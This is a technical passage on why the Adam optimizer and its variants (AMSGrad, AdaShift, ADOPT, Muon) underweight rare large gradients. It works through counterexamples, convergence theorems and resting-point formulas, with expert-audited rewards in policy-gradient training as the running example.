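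The rule agrees with four experiments that used random slopes: two by Taniguchi and colleagues, one by Zhou and colleagues, and one by Reddi and colleagues.

| Slopes | Share of large slopes | beta2 | N | Margin | Loss, 1/(2N) | Adam's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and −10 | 10% | 0.999 | 100 | 10% | 0.5% | Right |
| 2,500 and −50 | 2% | 0.999 | 20 | 2% | 2.5% | Wrong |
| 101 and −1 | 1% | 0.999 | 10 | 2% | 5% | Wrong |
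| 1,010 and −10 | 1% | 0.99 | 1 | 2% | 50% | Wrong |

For audits, N is the number of audits per window. With a 1% audit rate and beta2 = 0.999, N is 10 and the audited gradients lose about 5% of their pull. Adam then moves a parameter the wrong way only if the audits outweigh the routine gradient by less than 5%, which is a small error for most parameters. With beta2 = 0.95 and the same audit rate, N is only 0.2, which is too small for the approximation to hold, and the audits can lose most of their pull.

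All of this assumes that beta2 is chosen before the problem. If the problem is fixed first, a large enough beta2 can bring Adam close to a stationary point, and several convergence theorems rely on choosing beta2 after the problem.

### Other optimizers with the same flaw

Heilman and Mohanty extend their result to AdamW, NAdam (which gives the current gradient extra weight in the momentum), AdaMax (which divides by a decaying maximum of gradient sizes) and Muon. The proofs for NAdam and AdaMax closely follow the one for Adam.

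The AdamW example depends on a convenient choice of interval, from −4 to −2. Weight decay pulls x toward zero, which lies beyond the upper end, so it adds to the drift in the wrong direction. On the original interval from −1 to 1, weight decay would pull x away from the wrong end.

Muon keeps no second moment. It replaces the momentum of a whole weight matrix with a matrix that has the same directions but equal strength in each. With a single parameter, only the sign of m remains. The slopes 2 + δ, −1 and −1 then give one step to the left and two to the right, as long as m has the same sign as the slope each time. At beta1 = 0.9 this holds for δ below 0.011, which is about 200 times the limit for Adam with default settings in the same fixed order. Muon therefore has the same problem without using v, because taking the sign also discards the relative sizes of the gradients.

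### A divisor that never shrinks

The first repair, AMSGrad, directly addresses the error in the proof. It keeps the largest v seen so far and divides by its square root, so the effective learning rate can no longer rise. Reddi and colleagues, who proposed AMSGrad with their counterexamples, prove that its average regret falls at least as fast as 1/√T if the gradients are bounded and beta1 decreases over time. Heilman and Mohanty cite a later analysis that allows a constant beta1 below √beta2.

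In the problem with slopes 3, −1 and −1, the largest v is 8.21. Every step then uses the divisor 2.86, and x falls by 0.35 learning rates per cycle.

With AMSGrad, one extreme gradient can slow a parameter for the rest of training. After a spike of 200 among routine gradients of −1, AMSGrad would hold the routine steps at about a sixth of their normal length with beta2 = 0.999, and at about 1/45 with beta2 = 0.95, whereas Adam's steps would recover. Taniguchi and colleagues point out that the same weakness appears in the theory, since AMSGrad's guarantee needs a limit on every gradient, while SGD needs only a limit on the mean square. In their test with slopes of 2,500 and −50, AMSGrad moved in the right direction but very slowly.

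Results on real networks are mixed. Reddi and colleagues found that AMSGrad beat Adam on a small image classifier, but Zhou and colleagues found that it did worse than Adam on two larger ones. On ImageNet, a standard image benchmark, Taniguchi and colleagues measured practically the same accuracy for AMSGrad (81.17%) and AdamW (81.26%). Each team was promoting its own optimizer.

A running maximum may not help if the gradients only shrink. *AdaX* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes a problem in which the slope falls by a constant factor at every step and vanishes once x passes the optimum at zero. SGD can stop at zero with a suitable learning rate, because its steps shrink with the slope. Adam divides the shrinking slope by a shrinking √v, overshoots zero and gets no gradient to bring it back. For any beta2 there is a rate of decline at which AMSGrad does the same, because v is still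 rising when x passes zero, so the maximum is the current v. The example shows that AMSGrad fixes one problem caused by a short memory but not others, although rare audits don't produce this pattern of gradients.

Reddi and colleagues also suggest raising beta2 during training. Setting it to 1 − 1/t at step t makes v the plain average of all squared gradients so far. They prove convergence for this version too. But v adapts more and more slowly, and gradients from early training still count as much as recent ones after the model has changed.

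### A divisor that excludes the current gradient

AdaShift and ADOPT let v rise and fall but keep the current gradient out of it. The random version of the three-slope problem shows why this helps. Let the slope be 3 with probability 1/3 and −1 otherwise, so that its average is +1/3. Take the extreme case of no memory at all, beta2 = 0, in which Adam divides each slope by its own size. The alternative is to divide it by the size of the previous slope:

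```
Own size:        1/3 · (+1) + 2/3 · (−1)                     = −0.33

Previous size:   (average slope) · (average of 1/size)
                 = 1/3 · ( 1/3 · 1/3 + 2/3 · 1 )             = +0.26
```

The optimizer subtracts these averages from x, so the first moves x the wrong way and the second moves it the right way. The second average splits into a product because the previous slope is independent of the current one. Likewise, any v built only from earlier gradients is already fixed when the new sample arrives, so the average of g/√v is the true gradient divided by √v and has the right sign.

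Zhou and colleagues checked whether the harmful correlation occurs in practice. In a small network trained to recognize handwritten digits, the correlation between the squared gradient and v was 0.44 under Adam and about −0.01 when v left out the current gradient. In their test with slopes of 101 and −1, AdaShift moved the right way, and faster than AMSGrad did.

With momentum, AdaShift also has to keep m and v from sharing older gradients, so it builds m from only the latest n gradients and v from earlier ones. A small n gives little momentum, and a large n makes v out of date. In most of their experiments, Zhou and colleagues also used one divisor per layer, based on the layer's largest squared gradient. This makes AdaShift behave more like SGD with a separate learning rate for each layer.

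ADOPT avoids the choice of n by dividing each gradient before it enters the momentum. Taniguchi and colleagues prove that the gradient shrinks at the best possible rate for any beta2 if its mean square is bounded. In the problem with slopes of 2,500 and −50, ADOPT failed at default decay rates when they removed either of its two changes to Adam. In a more realistic test, they trained the language model GPT-2 with a batch of 96 instead of the usual 480, which makes the gradients noisier. Adam's loss spiked early and training failed, while ADOPT trained stably. With the larger batch, both worked and ADOPT did slightly better.

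The argument requires the slopes to come in random order. Taniguchi and colleagues give a counterexample to their own method, ADOPT, with slopes of 1.9, −1 and −1, where x should rise. If both decay rates are zero and the slopes repeat in this order, ADOPT divides 1.9 by 1, the first −1 by 1.9 and the second by 1. The results sum to 1.9 − 0.53 − 1 = 0.37, so x falls. Reshuffling the three slopes every cycle doesn't fix this, because a large slope is still more likely than chance to follow a small one, but drawing each slope independently does. The difference between shuffling and independent draws is negligible in large datasets, and independent random audits satisfy the condition.

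### What clipping does to the repair

Keeping the current gradient out of v can also make a step enormous, because v may be close to zero when an ordinary gradient arrives. Taniguchi and colleagues saw this early in training, especially when some parameters started at zero. They therefore recommend limiting the size of each divided gradient to t^(1/4) at step t. The limit is 5.6 after 1,000 steps, 10 after 10,000 and 32 after a million.

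Clipping reduces only the large gradients, so it brings back the bias that ADOPT was meant to remove. In the problem with slopes of 101 and −1, the average v is 103 and its square root is about 10.1. Without a limit, the large slope becomes 9.95 after division and the small one −0.099. With a limit of 5.6, the averages change as follows:

```
No limit:      0.01 · 9.95  −  0.99 · 0.099   =  +0.002
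Limit 5.6:     0.01 · 5.6   −  0.99 · 0.099   =  −0.041
```

The average step now points the wrong way, and it is about 20 times as large as the earlier average step, which pointed the right way. The direction is correct only once the limit exceeds about 9.8, which takes about 9,000 steps, or longer if v is still below its average. On this problem, a 1,000-step run with the recommended clipping would move the wrong way on average throughout.

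Clipped ADOPT is still guaranteed to converge, because the clipping limit keeps growing and eventually affects very few gradients. But the clipping term in the bound is proportional to 1/ε³, which is 10¹⁸ at the recommended ε of 10⁻⁶. The theorem therefore applies to very long training and guarantees nothing about the first few thousand steps. A looser limit would preserve more of the large gradients but would allow more of the instability that clipping is meant to prevent.

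## A quadratic with skewed data: where Adam comes to rest

In the three-slope problem the slopes are the same everywhere, so even a tiny bias moves the parameter to the end of its interval. On a quadratic loss the gradient grows as the parameter moves away from the minimum, so a bias can push the parameter only until the gradient stops it. The size of the bias determines how far it moves.

Let the loss be (θ − x)², where x is a new random data point at each step. The expected loss is lowest when θ equals the average of x, and SGD with shrinking steps converges to that value. Suppose x is −1 with probability 1/11 and 0.1 otherwise, which makes the average zero. At θ = 0, the gradient 2(θ − x) is +2 for one data point in eleven and −0.2 for the rest, so the rare large gradients and the common small ones cancel on average.

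### The Adam vector field

Dereich and Jentzen (2024), in *Convergence rates for the Adam optimizer*, describe Adam's average motion by a function they call the Adam vector field. Imagine holding the parameter at some value θ and sampling gradients there indefinitely. The two moments m and v keep fluctuating, but their distribution settles down. The field at θ is the average step Adam would then take, measured in learning rates:

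```
field(θ) = −E[ m / (√v + ε) ]

m = (1 − beta1) · Σ beta1^k · g_k
v = (1 − beta2) · Σ beta2^k · g_k²       k = 0, 1, 2, …
```

The gradients g_0, g_1, g_2, … are independent samples taken at the same θ. For SGD, the corresponding function is minus the average gradient, which is zero exactly at the stationary points.

The parameter moves during training, so m and v contain gradients from earlier parameter values. If the learning rate shrinks toward zero, the parameter moves less and less within one memory window, and the older gradients become nearly equivalent to fresh ones. The proof divides training into blocks of steps and makes three replacements in each. It computes all gradients in the block at the parameter value where the block began, swaps the gradients from before the block for fresh independent ones, and replaces the random steps with their average. The errors from all three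 replacements shrink with the learning rate, leaving a smooth path along the field. If neighboring paths converge, Adam's typical distance from the path is at most a constant times the square root of the current learning rate.

Adam therefore comes to rest where the field is zero. To see why this generally isn't the minimum, take the two-valued data at θ = 0, with beta1 = 0 and beta2 = 0.95. The mean square of the gradient is 0.4, so older gradients contribute about 0.38 to v. The current gradient then adds its own share:

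```
x = −1:     +2   / √(0.38 + 0.05·4)     =  +2.63     probability 1/11
x = 0.1:    −0.2 / √(0.38 + 0.05·0.04)  =  −0.32     probability 10/11

average  =  0.239 − 0.294  =  −0.055
```

Adam subtracts this average, so the parameter rises by about 0.055 learning rates per step even though it is already at the minimum. It can't rise beyond 0.1, because there the common data have zero gradient and the rare data still push it down. So for any decay rates, the average update is zero somewhere between 0, the average of the data, and 0.1, their more common value. With both decay rates at zero, Adam uses only the sign of each gradient and settles at the median, which here is 0.1.

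### The symmetry theorem

*Adam symmetry theorem* (Dereich, Do and colleagues, 2026) determines exactly when the offset disappears for this kind of problem. The loss is the squared distance to a data point that takes one of two values, either numbers or vectors. Adam converges to the minimizer for every batch size if and only if the data are symmetrically distributed, which for two different values means that both are equally likely.

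The theorem holds for independent data points, any ε above zero, and any fixed decay rates with beta1² smaller than beta2. The learning rate must never increase and must shrink to zero, but slowly enough that the parameter can still travel any distance. A schedule proportional to 1/n^r at step n qualifies if r is between 0 and 1. When the data are symmetric, the typical error is at most a constant times the square root of the learning rate, which is also the convergence rate for SGD.

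With symmetric data, any sequence of gradients at the minimizer is as likely as the same sequence with every sign reversed. Reversing the signs reverses m and leaves v unchanged, so the average of m/√v is zero. Dereich and colleagues prove this half of the result for all bounded symmetric data, not just data with two values.

The argument for skewed data uses the same kind of comparison as above, holding all gradients but one fixed and letting the remaining one take its two possible values. The larger value again raises its own divisor more, so the two contributions to m/√v don't cancel. This holds for every gradient in m, so all the errors point the same way and the field at the minimizer can't be zero. A second theorem then rules out convergence to the minimizer, because Adam can only converge to zeros of its field.

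This argument covers only a batch size of one, which is enough for the theorem because failure at a single batch size disproves convergence for every batch size. It does not rule out an offset of exactly zero for some skewed data set at some larger batch size. Data with more than two values are also harder to analyze, because their asymmetries can nearly cancel.

### How fast the offset shrinks

A companion theorem in the same paper limits the offset for a much wider class of problems. The expected loss must be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward at least as much as some fixed quadratic, and the individual losses must be smooth. The data must be bounded. The theorem also assumes that Adam's parameters stay bounded, which earlier work had proved for simple quadratics. With M data points per step, the typical error at step n is then at most

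```
C1 · (1 − beta2) / M  +  C2 · √(learning rate at step n)
```

for constants C1 and C2. The factor 1 − beta2 appears only once M exceeds some threshold; for smaller batches the first term is C1/M. SGD has the second term alone. More training shrinks that term to zero if the learning rate keeps falling, but the first one stays.

Dereich and colleagues estimate when the first term matters by comparing it with the square root of the learning rate. With M = 32 and beta2 = 0.95, the first term is 1/640 times its constant, and the square root of the learning rate is below 1/640 only when the learning rate is below about 0.0000024. Most of the final learning rates they list for published language models are higher, although one is 0.0000008. The comparison leaves out the constants on both terms, and rare auditing makes the first term's constant large.

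### A formula for the resting point

The short formula below comes from simplifying an expansion by Dereich and Jentzen, replacing the fluctuating v with its mean and ignoring ε. Neither paper gives this formula.

Let V be v without g_k, the gradient from k steps ago. If that gradient adds little to v, then

```
1/√v  ≈  1/√V  −  (1 − beta2)·beta2^k·g_k² / (2·V^(3/2))
```

Multiply by g_k and take the average. Because V is independent of g_k, the first term gives E[g]/√V and the second contains E[g³]. Adding up all the gradients in m with their weights gives

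```
E[m/√v]  ≈  E[g]/√V  −  c·E[g³] / (2·V^(3/2))

c = (1 − beta1)(1 − beta2) / (1 − beta1·beta2)
```

Setting this to zero, with V equal to E[g²], gives the condition for rest:

```
E[g]  ≈  c·E[g³] / (2·E[g²])
```

The left side would be zero at a stationary point, but Adam rests where the average gradient has the same sign as its average cube. At that point, the rare large gradients still outweigh the common small ones. Dereich and Jentzen prove that, as beta2 approaches one, the error of their fuller expansion shrinks like (1 − beta2)², while the term with the cube shrinks only like 1 − beta2. The short formula is therefore most accurate when beta2 is close to one and the memory window contains many large gradients. A sizable ε multiplies the right side by √V/(√V + ε), which moves the resting point closer to SGD's.

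For the squared distance, the condition becomes a statement about the data. Skewness is the average cubed deviation from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation, and it is positive when the rare large values lie above the mean. With M data points per step,

```
resting point  ≈  mean  −  (c/2) · skewness · standard deviation / M
```

This reproduces both rates in the theorem. Averaging M data points divides their standard deviation by √M and their skewness by √M, so the offset falls in proportion to 1/M. And c is close to 1 − beta2 when beta2 is near one, whatever beta1 is. For the data with values −1 and 0.1, where the minimum is at zero, the formula gives:

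| beta1 | beta2 | c | Resting point, M = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.050 | 0.023 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.034 | 0.016 |
| 0 | 0.999 | 0.0010 | 0.00045 |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.00099 | 0.00045 |

Momentum reduces the offset by about a third with the short window and hardly at all with the long one. The largest offset here is only 7% of the data's standard deviation, which is 0.32.

Dereich and colleagues simulated the same problem. They ran Adam for 600,000 steps with a learning rate of 1/n^0.99 on data with values −1 and w, and measured its distance from both the minimum and the zero of the field. They compared w = 0.1 with the symmetric case w = 1, raised beta2 in stages from 0.94 to 0.998, and varied the batch size M from 1 to 6. They conclude that the offset seems to shrink in proportion to 1/M and to 1 − beta2, and no faster. For w = 0.1, beta1 = 0.9 and M = 1, the formula gives a resting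 point of 0.018 at the smallest beta2 and 0.0009 at the largest.

Further runs used skew-normal data, which follow a bell curve that leans to one side. The skew ranged from strongly left through symmetric to strongly right. For the most right-skewed data, the formula gives an offset of about 4% of the standard deviation with beta1 = 0.6 and beta2 = 0.9, and 1.5% with 0.9 and 0.95. Ordinary skewness therefore shifts Adam's resting point very little, even with a short memory window.

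Another set of runs varied w from 1/256 to 128 with both decay rates at 0.9. The extremes are well outside the range where the formula applies. When w = 128, that value occurs once in 129 data points, but the memory window is only ten steps long. The formula then gives −3.3, although the resting point must lie between −1 and 0.

### Learning an average audited reward

The theorem applies exactly to audited rewards in one simple case. Suppose a parameter θ estimates the average expert reward, which might serve as the baseline in the policy gradient. Every output would earn a reward of 1 if an expert checked it, but experts check only 1% of outputs. After weighting, the reward is 100 for the 1% of outputs that are checked and zero for the rest. Training minimizes the squared distance between θ and these values, and the correct answer is θ = 1.

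The weighted rewards have a standard deviation of 9.95 and a skewness of 9.85, about ten times the maximum for a skew-normal distribution. With beta1 = 0.9, beta2 = 0.999 and one output per step, the formula gives a resting point of 0.951, so Adam's estimate stays about 5% too low however long it trains. This agrees with the 1/(2N) rule in the previous section.

With beta2 = 0.95 the formula gives −0.69, which is impossible because the resting point must lie between 0 and 1. The expansion assumes that one gradient adds little to v, which is false with only 0.2 audits per window.

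A direct calculation gives a resting point of about 0.005. Each audit still pushes the estimate by at most 5.8 learning rates, and in the roughly 100 steps before the next one, the routine gradient, 2θ, pulls it back toward zero. Once the last audit's contribution to v has decayed, Adam takes full-sized steps toward zero however small 2θ is. The push and pull balance only if θ is so small that the next audit usually arrives before v has finished falling. For θ = 0.005, that fall takes more than 300 steps.

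Such an extreme result requires a routine gradient with no noise of its own. Real gradients are noisy, and the noise keeps v from falling so far. The next table uses an audited gradient of +100 in 1% of steps and a routine gradient in the opposite direction at every step. SGD comes to rest where the routine gradient has an average size of 1. The table shows the size at which Adam does, with beta1 = 0.9:

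| Noise in the routine gradient (standard deviation) | beta2 = 0.999, formula | beta2 = 0.95, formula | beta2 = 0.95, direct estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | −0.7 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.95 | −0.7 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.6 |
| 30 | 0.995 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

With a short window, the audits lose most of their pull when the noise is small, but only about 14% of it when the noise is 30 and they account for just a tenth of v. The direct estimates average over the random gaps between audits and are only approximate, but the differences between the rows are much larger than any likely error.

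Larger batches are a more practical remedy than noise. For the average audited reward, whose correct value is 1, they give these resting points:

| Outputs per step | Audits per step | beta2 = 0.999 | beta2 = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.951 | about 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.995 | roughly 0.83 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.983 |

With 100 outputs per step, even the short window contains 20 audits, and the bias is below 2%. The bias therefore matters mostly in runs where a typical memory window contains few or no audits. In those runs, making the batch ten times larger reduces the bias about as much as making the window ten times longer. The larger batch requires ten times as many expert judgments per step, while the longer window requires no extra judgments but makes v slower to recover from each spike.

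A baseline that is too low would do little damage, since subtracting any constant leaves the average policy gradient unchanged. The policy's parameters matter more. Their gradient is the weighted reward times ∇ log π, which can have either sign, so a skewed reward doesn't always produce a skewed gradient. If audits push a parameter up and down equally often and equally hard, the cubed gradients cancel and there is no offset. If the audited gradients are all equally large but 60% of them push the parameter up, the average and the average cube both shrink to a fifth of what they would be if every audit pushed up, so the audits still lose about 5% of their average pull at beta2 = 0.999. When audited gradients differ in size, cubing gives the largest ones most of the influence on the offset, so an expert judgment that requires an unusually large correction loses more than one that requires a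 mild correction.

### Beyond quadratics and shrinking steps

These results don't require a convex loss, as long as Adam converges. The theorem that Adam can converge only to zeros of its field, as Dereich and colleagues state it, assumes only a smooth loss whose derivatives don't grow too fast, data with finite moments and a suitably shrinking learning rate. Many neural networks have such a loss. The theorem doesn't guarantee that Adam converges, but if Adam does, the formula for the average gradient applies to each parameter separately, under the same conditions as before.

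The offset comes from noise in the gradients. Ibragimov and Jentzen (2026), in *Unified convergence analysis for gradient descent optimization methods*, study Adam with exact gradients, computed from the whole data set at every step. They prove that it converges to a true stationary point for networks with smooth activations such as GELU, provided that the parameters stay bounded and the learning rate falls at a suitable rate. With exact gradients, v ends up measuring the same gradient as m, so there are no rare values to underweight. In ordinary supervised learning, a large model that fits every example perfectly comes close to this case, because the gradient for every example goes to zero. Random auditing stays noisy, because even a perfect policy would receive a weighted reward of 100 on some outputs and zero on the rest.

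On a curved loss, the distance between Adam's resting point and the minimum is the leftover average gradient divided by the curvature. For the average audited reward at beta2 = 0.999, the leftover gradient is about 0.1 and the curvature is 2, so the distance is about 0.05. In a direction with the same gradient noise but a hundredth of the curvature, the distance would be about 5. The loss changes slowly in such a direction, but the model's behavior may change quickly, particularly on outputs that the loss rarely measures.

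With a nonconvex loss, Adam can also lose a minimum. Suppose the audits hold a parameter in a shallow minimum, and on the far side their pull exceeds the routine gradient by at most 3%. If Adam weakens the audits' pull by 5%, its field has no zero there. The parameter drifts out of the minimum and continues until it meets a steeper slope, which might be far away.

With a constant learning rate and noisy gradients, Adam never settles at a single point. Dereich and Jentzen cite a proof of this for several problems. If the steps are small, the parameter's average position should be close to the zero of the field. For the average audited reward at beta2 = 0.999 and one output per step, the standard deviation of the parameter's fluctuations is about 2.2 times the square root of the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.01 it is 0.22, which hides an offset of 0.05. The standard deviation equals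 that offset at a learning rate of about 0.0005, roughly 200 times the threshold in the estimate for M = 32 and beta2 = 0.95. At lower learning rates, the offset is the larger error. Averaging the parameter over many steps would remove most of the fluctuation at any learning rate, but not the offset.

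## Theorems in which unmodified Adam reaches stationary points

On the skewed quadratic, Adam's offset shrinks in proportion to 1 − beta2, so anyone who knows the data can pick a beta2 that brings Adam as close to the minimum as they like. This doesn't contradict the failure theorems of Reddi and colleagues and of Heilman and Mohanty, who choose the decay rates first and then construct a problem on which Adam fails with those rates. The convergence theorems start with the problem and prove that every problem of a certain kind has a setting that works. Engineers usually work in this order too, starting with a model and a dataset and adjusting the settings until training works.

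### Choosing beta2 after the problem

*Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) proved that ordinary Adam can converge if beta2 is large enough for the problem and beta1 is below √beta2. *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shortens the proof and extends it from reshuffled data to independent random draws.

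Their loss f is the average of n mini-batch losses, f_1 to f_n. Each mini-batch gradient may change only at a limited rate as the parameters move, and the noise has to satisfy

```
‖∇f_1‖² + … + ‖∇f_n‖²  ≤  D1·‖∇f‖² + D0
```

D1 lets the noise grow with the full gradient, and D0 covers the noise that remains at a stationary point. If the learning rate falls as 1/√k at step k and beta2 exceeds a threshold, then after enough steps T a certain measure of the gradient has come down to at most

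```
C1·log T / ((1 − beta2)·√T)  +  C2·(1 − beta2)·√D0
```

More training removes the first term but not the second, so Adam reaches only a neighborhood of the stationary points. Near a stationary point, the measure is the squared gradient divided by √D0, so the theorem allows a remaining gradient of order √(1 − beta2). On the skewed quadratic the remaining gradient is of order 1 − beta2, so the neighborhood exists but can be much smaller than the bound. Raising beta2 also enlarges the first term, whose factor 1/(1 − beta2) is 20 at beta2 = 0.95 and 1,000 at 0.999.

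The proof uses the fact that the current gradient can change v by at most 2(1 − beta2) times the largest squared mini-batch gradient. Each mini-batch comes up about once in n steps, so v normally contains roughly 1/n of that largest square. The relative change in v is then at most about 2n(1 − beta2), which is small if v's memory window is much longer than n steps. If so, 1/√v is nearly predictable, and the average of g/√v is close to the true gradient divided by a constant. Momentum still mixes in old gradients, so the proof replaces x_k with the point (x_k − beta1^n·x_{k−n})/(1 − beta1^n), where gradients older than n steps almost cancel.

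In the simplest problem with a 1% audit rate, one of n = 100 equally likely mini-batches contains an audit. A window much longer than n steps then contains many audits, which is the same condition as in the three-slope problem. But later parts of the proof require 1 − beta2 to be at most a constant times 1/n⁵, which makes the window about 10 billion steps, up to a constant factor. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that the fifth power is tight, and it is probably far from tight for audits. By the 1/(2N) rule, audits that outweigh the routine gradient by 10% need a beta2 of only about 0.998. The theorem therefore shows that a safe beta2 exists but doesn't give a practical value for it.

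Zhang and colleagues also prove that some threshold is unavoidable. Their example has one loss of (1 + (n − 1)a)·x²/2 and n − 1 losses of −a·x²/2, where a is a positive constant. The average loss is x²/(2n), which has its minimum at zero. When beta1 and beta2 are both small, x goes to infinity, and the range of settings that cause this widens as n grows. (Heilman and Mohanty found flaws in an earlier version of the example, which used different functions.) Small values did less harm on real data. In tests of 2,500 combinations of beta1 and beta2 on two small image datasets, a large beta2 worked with almost any beta1, and the worst region, where both were small, had about 1.4 times the error.

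Since n is the dataset size divided by the batch size, smaller batches need a larger beta2. Zhang and colleagues reprint results for a language model with 1.2 billion parameters in which the best beta2 was 0.999 at batch sizes of 64 and 128, 0.99 at 512 and 1,024, and 0.95 at 2,048 and above. They also pass on a rule of thumb that changes beta2 to beta2^(B2/B1) when the batch size changes from B1 to B2. This keeps the number of samples in the memory window, and so the number of audits, roughly constant. At a 1% audit rate, 1,000 outputs per step and beta2 = 0.95, a window contains 200 audits. With ten outputs per step, the rule gives a beta2 of 0.9995 and about 195 audits.

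### When every sample's gradient vanishes

If D0 is zero, the neighborhood has size zero, and Zhang and colleagues prove that Adam's smallest expected gradient goes to zero at a rate of log T/√T, with beta2 fixed above the threshold. D0 can be zero only if every mini-batch gradient is zero wherever the full gradient is zero, as happens when a large network fits all its training examples perfectly.

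Whether audits satisfy this condition depends on what the audit weight multiplies. Suppose a model learns to predict the expert's rating, as in Christiano's scheme, and the weight multiplies the squared prediction error. An audited sample then has a gradient proportional to (prediction − rating)/p. If the model can match every rating, then once it does, this gradient is zero for every sample, however large 1/p is. The condition would fail if experts rated the same output differently, or if the routine gradient pulled the model toward predictions that differ from the ratings.

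In the policy gradient the weight multiplies the reward, which doesn't go to zero when the model does well. The gradient can still vanish, but only because ∇ log π does. Take a policy with two possible outputs, one worth a reward of 1 and the other 0. A single logistic parameter sets the probability s of the good output. Without a baseline, and with audits as the only source of reward,

```
true gradient         s(1 − s)
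sampled gradient      (1 − s)/p  with probability s·p,  otherwise 0
mean square           s(1 − s)²/p

mean square / (true gradient)²  =  1/(p·s)
```

As the policy becomes certain of the good output, this ratio approaches 1/p, which is large but finite. The noise therefore goes to zero along with the gradient, and the condition holds near the optimum.

With a baseline b, D0 = 0 no longer works. The bad output then also produces a gradient, b·s, with probability 1 − s, which adds a term b²/(1 − s) to the ratio. This term grows without limit as s approaches 1, because the noise fades more slowly than the squared gradient. Real language models are further from the special case. They need varied outputs for most prompts, and training often penalizes a policy that drifts too far from the original model, so neither ∇ log π nor the audit noise vanishes. The theorem also doesn't formally cover policy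 training, because it assumes a fixed list of losses, whereas a policy generates its own samples from a distribution that changes with its parameters.

For audited rewards, Adam with a fixed beta2 generally ends up in a neighborhood of a stationary point. Reaching the point itself requires settings that keep changing during the run or are chosen to match its length.

### Memory that grows with the length of training

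One way to do this is Reddi and colleagues' schedule, which sets beta2 to 1 − 1/t at step t. Several later theorems use the same schedule or fix beta2 at 1 − 1/T for a run of T steps. The window then spans the whole run and includes every audit, so the bias disappears as audits accumulate. For a run of a million steps, this means beta2 = 0.999999. Zhang and colleagues object that practitioners rarely tie beta2 to the length of a run.

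Adam can also converge when the first moment has a longer memory. Li, Jadbabaie and Rakhlin (2023), in *Convergence of Adam Under Relaxed Assumptions*, prove this for every beta2 between 0 and 1, provided that beta1 is close enough to one and the learning rate is small enough for the desired accuracy. The gradient noise must be bounded or have very thin tails. The weighted reward is at most 1/p, so audits can qualify, but the number of steps in the bound grows with 1/ε², which is 10¹⁶ at the default ε of 10⁻⁸.

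Li, Dong and Lin (2025), in *On the O(√d/K^{1/4}) Convergence Rate of AdamW Measured by ℓ1 Norm*, need only a finite variance σ². For both Adam and AdamW, they bound the average gradient over K steps, with the absolute values of all d entries added up, by a constant times

```
√d · (σ²·L·Δ)^(1/4) / K^(1/4)
```

plus a term that shrinks faster. L limits how fast the gradient changes, and Δ is the distance from the starting loss to its lower bound. Apart from the dependence on d, this matches the best possible rate for SGD. For Adam, beta2 can again take any value. The first moment does the work, with a memory of about √(Kσ²/(LΔ)) steps, so m stays close to the true gradient and few rare values remain for the division to suppress. The theorem also adds a stabilizing constant of σ²/d to v, which is about the average noise variance per parameter. That keeps the divisor from collapsing in the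 quiet stretches between audits, which is how the estimate of the average audited reward ended up near 0.005 instead of 1.

The variance grows like 1/p, where p is the audit rate, so the number of steps needed to keep this bound constant also grows like 1/p. Cutting the audit rate from 10% to 1% makes training about ten times longer but uses about the same number of expert judgments. SGD's bound scales with the audit rate in the same way.

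Li, Dong and Lin tested the settings on a skewed quadratic. The minimum is at 5, and the gradient there is −1 with probability 0.1 and +1/9 otherwise. They ran AdamW for 10 billion steps with a first-moment memory of 100,000 steps. It reached the minimum when the weight decay was 0.0001 or less, but a weight decay of 0.001 or more kept it away. They acknowledge that nobody trains networks with such settings and that ordinary ones may not guarantee convergence. They also cite language-model training runs in which the loss fell substantially while the gradient hardly shrank, so a theorem about stationary points may not describe what such runs achieve.

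### How division by v limits the damage from extreme gradients

So far Adam has at best matched SGD. In *Why Adam Can Beat SGD*, Jin, Liang and Zou (2026) prove an advantage for Adam, which comes from the same division that causes the bias.

Their argument concerns the sum of all squared steps in a run, which controls how far noise can carry the parameters. For SGD this is the squared learning rate times the sum of all squared gradients, so one extreme gradient can dominate it. For Adam, take beta2 = 1 − 1/T and a learning rate of η/√T. Without momentum, and apart from constants, each parameter's sum is then

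```
η² · Σ g_t² / (v_0 + g_1² + … + g_t²)   ≤   η² · log( 1 + (g_1² + … + g_T²)/v_0 )
```

where v_0 is a positive starting value for v. Every squared gradient appears in its own divisor, so the sum grows only with the logarithm of the total. The inequality holds for any sequence of gradients, whatever the noise. In 10,000 steps with gradients of size 1 and v_0 = 1, the logarithm is 9.2. If audits turn 1% of those gradients into spikes of 100, the sum of squared gradients rises about a hundredfold, but the logarithm rises only to 13.8.

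From this, Jin and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, Adam's average squared gradient over T steps is at most of order 1/√(δT), ignoring logarithms. They also show that for every SGD learning rate, there is a problem on which this average reaches order 1/(δ√T) with probability at least δ. At δ = 0.01, the factor that depends on δ is 10 for Adam and 100 for SGD.

A rough calculation shows where SGD's factor comes from. Suppose that, with probability δ, one gradient of size √(T/δ) arrives during the run. This adds only 1 to the variance. With a learning rate of 1/√T, SGD jumps by 1/√δ, and on a quadratic with curvature 1 it needs about √T steps to return. During that time the squared gradient is around 1/δ, and averaging over all T steps gives 1/(δ√T). Adam caps the push from a single spike, which limits the same jump to about 1, however small δ is.

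The disaster in this calculation happens at most once per run, whereas audits recur. With a window as long as the run, the hundredth audit adds only about 1% to v and keeps nearly all of its effect on the update. Adam can distinguish an expert's correction from an outlier only by how often gradients of that size have occurred before. If only one or two audits were expected in the whole run, Adam would damp their corrections as if they were outliers.

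The theorem assumes finite variance, and the version described here requires beta2 to depend on T. It compares worst cases, so it doesn't show that Adam beats SGD on any particular training problem.

### Infinite variance

Heavy-tailed noise has extreme values so often that its variance may be infinite. Analyses usually assume that the noise size raised to some power q between 1 and 2, called the tail exponent, has a finite average. When q = 2, this means the variance is finite. *Can Adaptive Gradient Methods Converge under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026), which is about AdaGrad, notes that earlier guarantees for Adam-type methods relied on gradient clipping or required knowing constants such as q. Three papers published between June and November 2026 then analyzed Adam itself.

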